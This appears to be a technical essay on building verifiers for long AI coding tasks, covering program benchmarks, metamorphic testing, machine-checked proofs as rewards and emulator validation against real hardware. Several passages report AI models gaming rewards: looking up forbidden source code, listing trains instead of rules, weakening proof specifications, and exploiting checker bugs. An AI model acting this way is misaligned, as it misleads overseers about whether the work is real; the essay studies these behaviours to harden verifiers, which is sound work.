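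| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Share of tests the agent never sees | 34% on average | 100% |
| Limits on each attempt | 1 billion tokens except on large programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Cost with Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Tasks Claude Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

Epoch AI criticises software benchmarks in general for spending only $1 to $10 on tasks that would take a person weeks. The average cost per task for Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench falls within that range. But Yang, Lieret and colleagues argue that the benchmark's limits didn't hold the models back, since agents chose to submit before reaching any limit in 98.1% of runs. Spending more also didn't guarantee better results, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $27 per task and did worse than Opus 4.7.

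Both sides may be right. The ProgramBench agents could have kept going, but they had no failing tests to show that they weren't finished. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit and submitted after 17 commands. Program size is a less convincing explanation, because half of ProgramBench's targets have fewer than about 8,600 lines, roughly half the length of gotree. Running the ProgramBench tasks with visible tests and a MirrorCode-sized budget would settle much of the question. Until then, a designer whose agent never copies a program successfully should change the feedback and the budget before deciding that the task is too hard.

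ProgramBench also describes a useful way to make tests in bulk. An AI agent explores the original program and its source code, tries inputs, and records the outputs as expected answers. It measures which lines of the program have run and writes more tests to reach the others. An automatic check flags weak tests, such as those that only look at whether the program exited normally. A trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of the tests on average without this check and 3.7% with it. The team then deleted the tests that the wrong program still passed.

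They also deleted any test on which the original program gave varying results. This prevents correct copies from failing because they print the time or use random numbers, but it leaves that behaviour unchecked, so a copy without a working random-sampling command could still pass. The designer can recover some of these tests by setting the clock to a fixed time before each run. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts a random sequence) is less reliable, because a correct copy may use a different method to generate random numbers.

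The tests ran about 80% of the original's lines on average, which is more than most developers' own tests. But running a line doesn't show that it is correct, since it can work on one input and fail on another. When Yang, Chen and colleagues added Csmith's programs to the existing tests for GCC and LLVM, the share of code that ran didn't rise significantly, even though Csmith had found hundreds of bugs that those tests missed.

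Memorisation is difficult to judge here too. When models had to use a different language from the original, both Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, which would be consistent with them partly relying on remembered code, but all three GPT models improved. When models had internet access, AI judges flagged the three stronger ones for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code, which the prompt had forbidden.

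### Building a compiler with GCC as a guide

Besides scoring a finished program, the reference can also help an agent find its mistakes. Carlini (2026) found this at Anthropic, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, when he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a new C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. He wasn't training the model, but a training task of this size would run into the same difficulties.

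At first the agents could work in parallel because the test suites contained hundreds of separate failures, and each agent could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, the harness could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. When one file out of 1,000 causes the failure, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in about ten builds. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled a particular pair of files, and finding those took a further search.

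This trick relies on the two compilers producing files that fit together. It would work for other projects with fixed boundaries between their parts, but in MirrorCode the agent designs its program's internal structure itself, so the program has no parts that can be swapped with the reference program's.

After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it called GCC for a part of the x86 startup code that has to fit into 32 kilobytes, because its own output was over 60. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Carlini discloses all of this. A reward based only on whether the kernel started would have given full credit to a compiler that couldn't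 do the whole job, which is a good reason to remove the reference program from the scoring machine, as MirrorCode does.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He concluded that the verifier has to be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks for every change.

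The comparison with GCC also didn't show how slow the compiled programs were. With every optimisation switched on, Claude's compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation switched off. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed either. A designer who cares about speed can measure it against the same reference, for instance by counting the instructions each compiled program executes and setting a limit relative to GCC's count. Instruction counts vary less between runs than clock time does, so a correct and reasonably fast compiler would be less likely to fail because the scoring machine was busy.

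## Checking general rules when no reference program exists

For some projects, such as a new kind of database or a route planner for a company's own delivery vans, no existing program produces answers that a verifier could treat as correct. The verifier can still check rules that every correct program satisfies. It can test the rules on particular runs, or a machine can prove that the program satisfies them on every input. In both cases, the designer has to work out what the simplest program that satisfies the rules would do, because training may well produce it.

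### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a program that computes sines. The sine of $x$ always equals the sine of $\pi - x$, so the program should give the same answer for 1.3 and for about 1.8416. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. This kind of rule is called a metamorphic relation.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using these relations to build new tests from ones the program had already passed. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from $x$ to $y$ must equal the distance from $y$ to $x$. And if the shortest path passes through $v$, the shortest distances from $x$ to $v$ and from $v$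 to $y$ must add up to the distance from $x$ to $y$. Together, these two checks expose a one-line mistake in a version of the program that returns a plausible distance of 34.

A relation that holds for every correct program is a complete oracle, since correct programs always pass. It is rarely a sound one, because incorrect programs can pass too. For example, a route planner that doubles every distance passes both of the checks above. The designer also has to make sure that the relation holds. On a map with one-way streets, the trip back can be longer than the trip out, so a verifier that required equal distances would reject correct planners.

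### Finding faults in compilers and databases

Two families of relations have found large numbers of bugs in mature software. One of them tests compilers. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, call two programs $P$ and $Q$ equivalent modulo a set of inputs $I$ if

$$Q(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in I$$

The programs may behave differently on other inputs. Because they agree on $I$, a correct compiler must produce compiled versions that also agree on $I$. This check can test a compiler without comparing it to a second one.

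The tool Orion first compiles a program without optimisation, runs it, and records its outputs and which lines ran. It then makes variants, usually about eight, by randomly deleting statements that didn't run. It compiles each variant at several levels of optimisation and runs it on the same inputs. If an output differs from the recorded one, the compiler has made a mistake.

Deleting unused code can expose a bug because the compiler has to translate the program for all inputs, and the deletion changes which optimisations it applies. In one case, Orion deleted unused lines from a program in GCC's test suite. This made one function short enough for Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, to merge it into the code that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted, and the compiled program crashed.

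In eleven months, Le and colleagues sent 195 bug reports to the developers of GCC and LLVM, who confirmed 147 distinct bugs and fixed 110 of them. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, which is usually more serious than a compiler crash because it may go unnoticed. All but four of the reports came from variants of programs generated by Csmith, the random program generator. None of the original programs had triggered a bug, so the faults were found through the relation. Later versions of the method also insert code or change lines that do run, and with them the project had reached 1,141 reports and 636 fixes by the time of Su, Afshari and colleagues' slides, *EMI Testing*.

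The other family tests databases, where a reference program is often of limited use. Rigger's conference slides quote CockroachDB's developers, who couldn't use the similar database Postgres as an oracle because the two interpret some queries differently. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, Rigger and Su (2020) instead compare a database's answer to one query with its answers to three narrower ones.

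In the query language SQL, a condition such as "age over 30" can be true, false or NULL, which means unknown, so every row belongs to exactly one of three groups. Suppose a table has 100 customers, of whom 60 are over 30, 35 are not, and 5 have no recorded age. The tester runs one query for the rows where the condition is true, one for those where its negation is true, and one for those where it is NULL. Together, the results must contain the same 100 rows as a query with no condition.

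The same idea works for summaries. The largest value in the table must equal the largest of the three groups' maximums. For averages, the tester has to add up the groups' sums and divide by their combined count, because averaging the three averages gives the wrong answer when the groups differ in size.

Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in MySQL, SQLite, CockroachDB and other widely used databases, and developers fixed 125 of them. In 77 cases the database returned a wrong result without an error message. The method has kept finding faults in later versions. Wang reported a case in MySQL 8.0.43 where the plain query returned two rows and the partitioned one returned one (*SELECT vs. TLP partitioning query returns different cardinalities*).

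### What an empty program can pass

An agent in training could satisfy the same relations without building anything useful. A database that returns no rows for any query passes because its three partial results and its full result are all empty. A compiler that turns every source program into one that prints nothing passes Orion's test. A shop's search engine that never finds anything passes the rule that adding a filter must never add results.

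Combining relations excludes some of these programs. The table shows five wrong sine programs and the checks that each would pass on randomly chosen inputs. The third check uses the fact that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1.

| Program's answer $P(x)$ | $P(\pi - x) = P(x)$ | $P(-x) = -P(x)$ | $P(x)^2 + P(\pi/2 - x)^2 = 1$ | $P(1) = 0.8415$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
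| Always 0.7071 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $-\sin x$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $\sin 3x$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $\sin 3x$, with a stored answer for $x = 1$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A program that returns a constant can't pass all three relations, but one that computes $-\sin x$ or $\sin 3x$ can. Checking one known answer, such as $\sin 1 \approx 0.8415$, rules out both, unless the agent has stored that answer. The designer should therefore hide the known answers and also test the relations at those inputs. For example, a program that computes $\sin 3x$ but has stored the answer for 1 returns 0.8415 for 1 and 0.1411 for $\pi - 1$, so it fails the relation $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$.

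*Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020) describes a method that complements partitioning for databases. The tester picks a row, writes a query whose condition that row meets, and checks that the row appears in the result. A database that always returns nothing fails immediately. A database that ignores conditions and returns every row passes this test but fails partitioning, because the three queries together return 300 rows from a 100-row table.

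Both checks can still miss a database that treats every comparison as true. In the example above, its three partial results would contain 100, 0 and 0 rows, which add up to the right total. It would also return the chosen row whenever the condition was a plain comparison. Some conditions must therefore include a negation, such as "not over 30" for a customer aged 20. The designer can find gaps like this before training by writing a dozen deliberately bad programs and checking that each one fails.

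The designer can also get known answers by starting from the answer and constructing the input. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* describes a tool that generates queries together with their correct results. The tool splits one large table into smaller ones, so the tester knows what the database should return when it joins them again. The designer then has an unlimited supply of input-output pairs without a reference program, but only for the kinds of query the tool can construct.

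### Using a relation during training

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a metamorphic relation can prevent reward hacking, using logic puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks that the rule gives the correct label for every listed train.

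A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by answering that train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, leave properties such as colour unchanged, and check the same answer again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming. The renaming also caught some models' lists that were written as a rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

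GPT-5 took such a shortcut on only 4 of 1,000 puzzles, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano solved about 3% and took a shortcut on 74%, so about 96% of the answers that the simple check accepted were false positives. The earlier table of success rates shows the same effect, but here false rewards also became far more common as correct solutions became rarer. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned more, going from 0 to 32 to 84 as Helff and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high.

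They attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because the models they believe were trained without such rewards never took shortcuts. This comparison alone is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models that were trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model the same way, except that one was rewarded using the simple check and the other using the check with renamed objects. About halfway through the first run, the model began to earn rewards for answers that failed after renaming. By step 500, its scores on the two checks differed by about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the second run, the difference stayed near zero.

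A gap of zero only rules out shortcuts that depend on names. A model could also describe each eastbound train by a combination of colours and lengths that no other train in the puzzle has. That answer would still pass after the renaming, but it only lists the trains and would probably fail on new ones. Helff and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, but their method needs few resources and is easy to apply to software. A verifier can rename the files, users and columns in a test, or shift all the dates by a week, and rerun the submitted program. Programs that recognise particular tests will tend to fail.

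A model can satisfy relations that require an answer to stay the same by never changing its answer. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) addresses this by training on two kinds of relation. Its tasks ask how a change to a case affects the conclusion that follows from a set of norms. Some changes only reword the case or add irrelevant details, and the model earns reward for keeping its answer. Other changes alter the support for a conclusion or the priority of a norm, and the model earns reward for changing its answer correctly. A solver provides the correct labels, so the method still needs an oracle, but a designer can copy the mixture. For a database, some tests could reorder the rows, which shouldn't affect a total, and others could add a sale of $10, which should raise the total by exactly $10.

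### Proof as a reward

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, while metamorphic tests cover only the inputs that the verifier runs. In a language such as Dafny, a verified program consists of the code, a specification, and annotations that help with the proof. The specification contains preconditions, which must hold when the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. A proof checker breaks the specification into many small obligations, such as showing that the program never reads past the end of a list, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one.

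Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for a value $x$ in a list $a$ of length $n$. It returns a position $i$, counting from 0, and returns $n$ if $x$ isn't there. The specification has three postconditions:

- $0 \le i \le n$
- if $i < n$, then $a[i] = x$
- no element before position $i$ equals $x$

Together, these requirements leave exactly one right answer for every list. If the designer forgets the third, a program that always returns $n$ meets the specification, and the checker will correctly prove this for every possible input, even though the program never finds anything. An impossible precondition is even worse. If the specification requires a list whose length is both 3 and 4, no input qualifies, so the checker accepts any program.

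An agent that can edit the specification can create these holes itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models to write verified programs, lists weak and empty specifications as a recurring form of reward hacking. Checking specifications by eye isn't a reliable defence. The thesis cites a mathematical benchmark on which even experts made many errors when judging whether a formal statement kept the meaning of the informal one.

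Ma and colleagues trained agents with a reward designed to prevent this. The agent gets a fixed specification and writes the code and the proof over as many as 20 turns, with access to the checker's error messages. An audit compares the specification in the submitted program with the original and rejects any change. It also looks for commands that make the checker assume a statement instead of proving it. The score depends on the audit as well as on the proof:

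| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Within these ranges, the score rises with the share of obligations the agent has proved. The verifier counts the obligations before the attempt begins, so an agent can't raise its score by adding and proving trivial statements.

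After training, the model could write both the code and a complete proof for 93.5% of held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real repository issues, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. A reward of the same design that gave credit only for complete proofs reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. The test sets may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with 62 programs for DafnyBench and as few as 16 for SWE-Proof. Even with only 62 programs, the DafnyBench gain over crediting only complete proofs would be 14 programs, which is unlikely to be chance.

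Each proof in SWE-Proof is about a separate Python program that models the behaviour the fix should have, so it doesn't establish that a patch to the repository itself works. When the agent also had to submit such a patch, training raised the share of issues whose patch passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%. Some of the remaining failures may be correct patches rejected by overly strict tests, which are common in SWE-bench Verified, the source of the issues.

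The audit keeps the agent from weakening the specification, but it can't detect that the original was too weak. The bad programs from the previous section can help with that. If the checker can prove that a program returning a constant meets the specification, the designer has left something out. Getting the specification right takes little effort for a search function, but a project that takes months would need one far longer than the typical 16 lines in DafnyBench or 117 in SWE-Proof. Writing it could be a large part of the project.

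### Where verified software still fails

The compiler CompCert is good evidence that proofs work in large programs. Its developers proved that when it successfully compiles a program, the result behaves as the source code requires. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler it tested. Le and colleagues tested CompCert less heavily with Orion and also found faults only outside the proved parts.

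Csmith did find bugs in parts the proof didn't cover. Six were in the front end, the stage that reads the source code, which the developers hadn't yet proved correct. One made a comparison involving −1 false when it should have been true. The developers responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of that stage.

CompCert can also fail without contradicting its theorem, because the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. Su and colleagues show versions of CompCert that stopped with an internal error on some test programs. That's much better than producing wrong code, but a reward based on this theorem alone would give an agent full reward for a compiler that rejects every program. The designer would also have to require the compiler to accept a set of ordinary programs.

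In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems that spread data over several servers and whose developers had proved their core protocols correct. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, even though they searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

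Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the ordinary code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. Two bugs were in specifications, one of which allowed the system to carry out the same request twice. The other three were in the tools that ran the proofs, and two of these could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

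A bug in the proof tools is unlikely to matter to an ordinary developer, who would have to make a mistake that happened to trigger it. An agent in training makes thousands of attempts and earns a reward whenever the checker accepts one, so it's much more likely to find the bug and keep using it. The designer should therefore run the proof checker on a separate machine, treat any crash or unusual exit as a failure, and run ordinary tests on the unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

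The CompCert bug most relevant to an emulator came from its description of the hardware. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof hadn't prevented this because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. A proof about a Game Boy Advance emulator would likewise depend on a description of the console, and the only way to find errors in that description is to run programs on the console itself.

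## How emulators of old computers and consoles were checked against real machines

An emulator runs software written for one machine on another. It stores the old machine's memory and registers (the few values a processor works on directly) as ordinary variables. It reads the software's instructions one at a time and updates those variables to match what the real processor would have done. Other code imitates the video and sound chips. Manufacturers rarely published a complete description of these machines, so emulator developers have spent decades comparing their programs with the hardware. Later checks repeatedly found errors in emulators that had already passed a different kind of check.

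### What cycle accuracy adds

A clock drives the chips in a console, and most instructions take several clock ticks, called cycles. The simplest emulators carry out a whole instruction at once and then advance the other chips by the same number of cycles. This produces the right register values but can get the order of events wrong. A real processor might read memory in the second cycle of an instruction and write to it in the fifth, while the video chip draws part of the picture in between. *cycle stepped 6502* (floooh, 2019) describes a new emulator of the 6502, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s, that advances one cycle at a time. A cycle-accurate emulator is one that matches the real machine's state at every cycle.

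Reproducing a console's timing accurately takes a lot of computing power. An emulator of the Super Nintendo (SNES), a console from 1990, can draw the picture a whole line at a time, at about 15,750 lines a second. To draw each pixel at the right moment, it has to coordinate the processor and the video chip more than ten million times a second.

Old games are good at exposing an emulator's timing errors because their developers wrote for one fixed machine. A trick that worked on that machine could stay in the game even if it worked by accident, so the emulator has to reproduce the behavior the trick relied on.

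### Playing the games

For years, developers usually checked emulators by playing popular games and fixing whatever looked wrong. *State of Emulation II* (Near, 2007) describes how this led to per-game patches. Suppose a game crashes because an emulator's timing is slightly off. The developer could correct the timing, but it's easier to speed up the emulated processor. That breaks other games, so the developer makes the emulator check which game is running and speed up only for that one, which stops the crash without correcting the timing.

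Near, who also wrote as byuu, developed the SNES emulator bsnes and refused to use per-game patches, but the emulator did have workarounds that applied to every game. It drew each line at cycle 512 of that line, because drawing it two cycles earlier broke Battle Blaze and drawing it four cycles later broke another game. The racing game Uniracers wrote to the memory for moving objects while the screen was being drawn, and on a real console the data always landed at one particular address, for reasons nobody knew. Near sent all such writes, from any game, to that address, and admitted that this was effectively a per-game patch.

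In August 2007 Near announced that testers had tried every commercial SNES game, apart from those with extra chips in the cartridge, and that the emulator bsnes had no known bugs. Near added that this didn't prove the emulator was perfect, and expected that emulating the video chip more accurately wouldn't fix any games.

*State of Emulation III* (Near, 2010) reports that when the emulator bsnes began to draw each pixel separately, a shadow appeared under the player's plane in *Air Strike Patrol*. The game makes the shadow by briefly dimming the screen partway through a line, which emulators that drew whole lines at once couldn't show. Nobody had noticed that the shadow was missing, even though it marks where bombs will land and the game was harder to play without it.

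The testers had also missed a crash near the end of the game Speedy Gonzales, where hitting a required switch froze every emulator. The game was stuck in a loop, reading an address with no memory behind it. On the console, such a read returns whatever value last crossed the bus, the set of wires that connects the processor to memory. Eventually, a background transfer happens just before the read and leaves the value that ends the loop.

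Playing a game in an emulator is mostly an implicit oracle, meaning that it catches obvious faults such as crashes and garbled pictures. If the emulator fails to draw a shadow, a player who has never seen that shadow can't tell that it's missing.

The opposite problem arose when people tested new games on emulators. Near's *Why Accuracy Matters* (byuu, 2011) describes a website with more than a thousand fan-made versions of Super Mario World, about half of which didn't run on a real SNES. The cause was a popular tool for adding music. The real sound chip makes echoes by writing earlier sound into memory. The tool's developers tested on an emulator that skipped this step, so they didn't notice that their tool set impossibly large echo buffers. On a console, the echo overwrites the music program and the game crashes.

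*State of Emulation I* (Near, 2014), evidently written in about 2004, gives similar examples from fan translations. One translation of the role-playing game Ys IV shows no text on a real SNES because it writes to video memory when the console doesn't allow it. These people worked until the result looked right on the machine they had, with no intent to cheat, and an agent rewarded for matching an inaccurate emulator will do the same.

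A verifier can catch many per-game patches with a simple metamorphic test. It blanks the game file's header or changes some unused bytes, then runs the game again. Near points out that a real SNES never reads the header, which holds details such as the title, so a game with a blank header runs normally. An emulator that recognises games by their header or checksum may behave differently after the change, although the console wouldn't. This test wouldn't catch the Uniracers workaround, which applied to every game.

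### Exercising the processor

Games use only some of what a processor can do. In the early 1990s, Frank Cringle wrote a far more systematic test program for the Z80, the processor in the ZX Spectrum and many other home computers. *8080/8085 CPU Exerciser*, which adapts the program to an older Intel processor, explains the method. The exerciser runs a group of related instructions with many inputs. After each instruction runs, it merges the registers and flags (single bits that record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero) into a running checksum. At the end of the group, it compares the checksum with one from a physical chip.

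The full set takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes on an 8080 running at 2 MHz. One wrong flag almost certainly changes the checksum, but the checksum doesn't show which operation went wrong, so it gives an agent very little feedback.

Cringle's *ZEXALL* comes in two versions. ZEXDOC checks only the flags described in the manual, and ZEXALL also checks two that the manual leaves out, so an emulator can pass the first and fail the second. An emulator that passes both may still be wrong. For example, the exerciser needs working jumps to run, but it doesn't test them thoroughly.

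ZEXALL also tests very little of the behavior of a hidden register that emulator developers call MEMPTR. The Z80 uses this 16-bit register internally, mostly to handle addresses, and no instruction reads it directly. But an instruction that tests a bit in memory copies bits 11 and 13 of MEMPTR into the two undocumented flags, so an emulator has to track how each instruction changes MEMPTR. ZEXALL always runs the same setup code before this instruction, so it covers only one of the many ways the register can get its value.

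*MEMPTR, esoteric register of the ZiLOG Z80 CPU* (Boo-boo, 2006) describes how a group of enthusiasts worked out the rest, about thirty years after the chip went on sale. They found that the CPD instruction subtracts 1 from MEMPTR, so they could run it repeatedly and watch the visible bits. If bit 13 first changes on step $k$, the thirteen bits below it held $k - 1$ at the start. This takes at most 8,192 steps and, together with bit 13 itself, reveals 14 of the 16 bits. The top two never reach a flag, so an emulator can get them wrong without affecting any program. This method let the group test each instruction and publish a rule for what it does to MEMPTR.

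Others then wrote tests for MEMPTR, including *Mark Woodmass' Tests* in 2008. Patrik Rak's *z80test* compares an emulator with results from a real ZX Spectrum, and one version checks MEMPTR's visible bits after every instruction. Rak warns that this version probably misses many faults, because he didn't choose its inputs with MEMPTR in mind.

Another version tests behavior discovered in 2012. Developers had disagreed for years about how two instructions, SCF and CCF, set the undocumented flags. The answer depends on whether the previous instruction changed the flags, so testing each instruction separately can't reveal it, no matter how many inputs the tests use.

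### Test programs and transistors

To check the timing of a whole console, developers wrote small test programs, ran them on the real machine first, and treated its results as correct. A developer known as blargg wrote many of these for Nintendo's consoles. The Mooneye project did the same for the original Game Boy, and it records which models of the console pass each test. Near credits blargg's research for most of the information behind bsnes's emulation of a test register in the SNES's sound processor.

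These tests can be wrong too, especially if nobody has run them on the right hardware. Alyosha, who develops the Game Boy Advance emulator GBAHawk, describes a test of the memory in which cartridges save a player's progress. The test wrote a value and read it back immediately, and GBAHawk failed it. The test's author had only tried it on a modern replacement cartridge. Alyosha bought a board with a memory chip that matches the ones in original cartridges. The chip needs time to finish writing, so the test failed there too, which showed that GBAHawk's behavior was correct.

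A test program runs on the machine it tests, so it can only report state that software can read. The Visual 6502 project avoided this limit by photographing a 6502 chip through a microscope, tracing its transistors and simulating the circuit. Anyone can read the state of any wire in the simulation at any cycle.

Simulating the 6502's transistors was useful because ordinary 6502 test programs check their own results and come with no reference record of bus activity, according to NESdev Wiki's *6502TestPrograms*. NESdev Wiki's *6502 all 256 Opcodes* describes automated tests that go through every possible instruction code in about three minutes and measure how many cycles each one takes, which memory it accesses and which registers it uses. In *Getting into way too much detail with the Z80 netlist simulation*, floooh describes studying a similar simulation of the Z80 before writing a new emulator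 of that chip. These simulations treat transistors as simple switches, so they can't reproduce behaviour that depends on voltage or temperature.

### What one test record contains

The SingleStepTests collections, which began with the work of the developer Tom Harte, provide machine-readable tests for emulators. Each test gives the registers and memory before and after a single instruction, and most of the suites also list the bus activity in each cycle. *Single Step*, a package of the 6502 tests, has 10,000 tests for each of the 256 instruction codes.

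One test in Daniel Balsom's *80386* suite, which he recorded from a physical Intel chip, runs an instruction that adds a byte in a register to a byte in memory. At the start, the register holds 168 and memory address 1,015,585 holds 11. At the end, that address holds 179, some flags have changed, and the processor has moved forward four bytes in the program. An emulator that produces those values passes the first part of the test.

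The record then lists 24 cycles. The table shows them next to those of a hypothetical emulator whose author assumed that the result is written straight back to memory.

| Cycles | Real chip | Hypothetical emulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Fetches ten bytes of code | The same |
| 11 | Idle | The same |
| 12–13 | Reads 11 from address 1,015,585 | The same |
| 14–15 | Fetches two bytes of code | **Writes 179 to address 1,015,585** |
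| 16–17 | Fetches two bytes of code | Fetches two bytes of code |
| 18–19 | **Writes 179 to address 1,015,585** | Fetches two bytes of code |
| 20–23 | Idle | The same |
| 24 | Halts | The same |

The emulator ends with the right registers and memory and takes the right number of cycles. It fails only because its write comes four cycles early. An early write to ordinary memory would do no harm, but if the address controlled screen brightness, the brightness would change at the wrong pixel, and an effect like the shadow in Air Strike Patrol would be drawn incorrectly.

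Balsom also describes an emulator that writes to memory too often, a fault that the final values can't reveal. If it wrote 11 back and then 179, the memory would still end up correct. But a chip that acts on every write, such as one that sends data to a printer, would act twice.

Comparing cycles can also make a correct emulator fail. Balsom used a 386EX, which moves 16 bits at a time, whereas the more common 386DX moves 32. An accurate emulator of the 386DX can't match these records cycle by cycle, so he recommends the suite mainly for checking registers and memory. Each record also includes about 14 cycles that come from how he starts and stops the instruction.

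Random inputs can also miss important cases. If a test adds two random 16-bit numbers, the chance that the result is zero is 1 in 65,536, so 5,000 such tests have only about a 7% chance of checking the flag for a zero result. Balsom therefore made extreme values more likely and added special values such as 0 and 1, which gave better coverage with far fewer tests.

Before using one of these suites, a designer should find out where its answers came from. The answers in the SingleStepTests suites for the 8088 and NEC V20 come from physical chips, but those for the 68000 and SH4 come from emulators. The answers in SingleStepTests' *65x02 Tests* come from an implementation that agrees with all available documentation and passes every other published test. SingleStepTests' *huc6280* warns that its tests are only as good as Mesen, the emulator that produced them. An experimental suite also exists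 for the ARM7TDMI, the Game Boy Advance's main processor.

### A real 8088 beside the emulator

The Intel 8088, the processor in the original IBM PC, is unusually hard to emulate cycle by cycle. One part of the chip fetches instructions ahead of time into a queue, while another part carries them out. How long an instruction takes depends on what is in the queue, so Intel's published timings are of little use.

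*Hardware Validating an Emulator* (2023) describes how Balsom checked his emulator, MartyPC, against a real 8088 processor. He connected the processor to an Arduino, a cheap microcontroller board that can set and read the chip's pins and drive its clock one tick at a time. At first he loaded the same register values into the chip and the emulator, ran one instruction on both, and compared the registers afterwards. The instructions could be random, so he could generate as many tests as he wanted.

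Loading and reading the registers disturbed the instruction queue, so this method didn't check the timing properly. Jonsson had used a similar setup earlier and also reported, in *VirtualXT hardware validator*, that its cycle counts couldn't always be trusted. Balsom therefore reset the chip once and then ran it in step with the emulator, without reading its registers. For every cycle, he compared their bus activity and when they took bytes from the queue. In one example, the emulator finished an instruction three cycles early because it had left out a delay, probably one that occurs when the chip abandons a fetch. Balsom couldn't see how he would have made MartyPC cycle-accurate without the real chip.

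The link between the Arduino and the PC was too slow to run whole programs. Even the memory test that an IBM PC runs when it starts would probably have taken hours. Recording the results once and sharing them avoids this problem. Balsom, posting as GloriousCow, later released a suite of more than 3 million tests for the 8088, covering nearly 90 million cycles.

The measuring equipment can also introduce errors. *Arduino8088* warns that some versions of the chip lose their contents if the clock runs too slowly. For the 80386 suite, Balsom accepted a test only if the chip gave the same result twice in a row, and then replayed it from the finished file. He also planned to keep a public list of tests that turn out to be faulty. Anyone who trains agents on recorded answers should do the same.

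### Software that nobody wrote as a test

Some of the hardest checks for emulators were demos, short audiovisual programs written to show off what a machine can do, not to test emulators. Two demos for the original IBM PC, 8088 MPH (2015) and Area 5150 (2022), change the video card's settings at exact moments while it draws the picture. An emulator whose processor runs a few cycles fast or slow gets the effects wrong. The emulator MartyPC ran both demos in 2023.

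One of the hardest checks for Game Boy Advance emulators began as the introduction to a game. The game's developer, cirote3, found that the popular emulator mGBA differed too much from the console to keep the sound in time with the scenes. He turned the introduction into a benchmark called CiroteMark, which counts the cycles the sequence takes and shows the difference from a real console. He hadn't tried to make it difficult, but the code loads each scene while the previous one is still playing, which uses many parts of the console at once.

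Mesen was the closest emulator at first, with a difference of +133 cycles, while GBAHawk was at −1,650. Alyosha saved the emulator's state at many points to find where the count went wrong. The last fault was in how GBAHawk emulated the console's reading ahead from the cartridge. GBAHawk stopped reading at every 128-kilobyte boundary, whereas the real console keeps attempting reads that fail, which occasionally delays something else by one cycle. After he fixed this, the difference was zero.

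When Alyosha announced the result, cirote3 noticed that the picture was still wrong, with a few lines missing from a train. A cycle count is a single total, so it can't detect a drawing error that takes no extra time, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GBAHawk's difference had gone from −1,650 to +295 before it reached zero. Soon afterwards, while working through another developer's processor tests, Alyosha found that GBAHawk had had a bug in ordinary instructions from the beginning.

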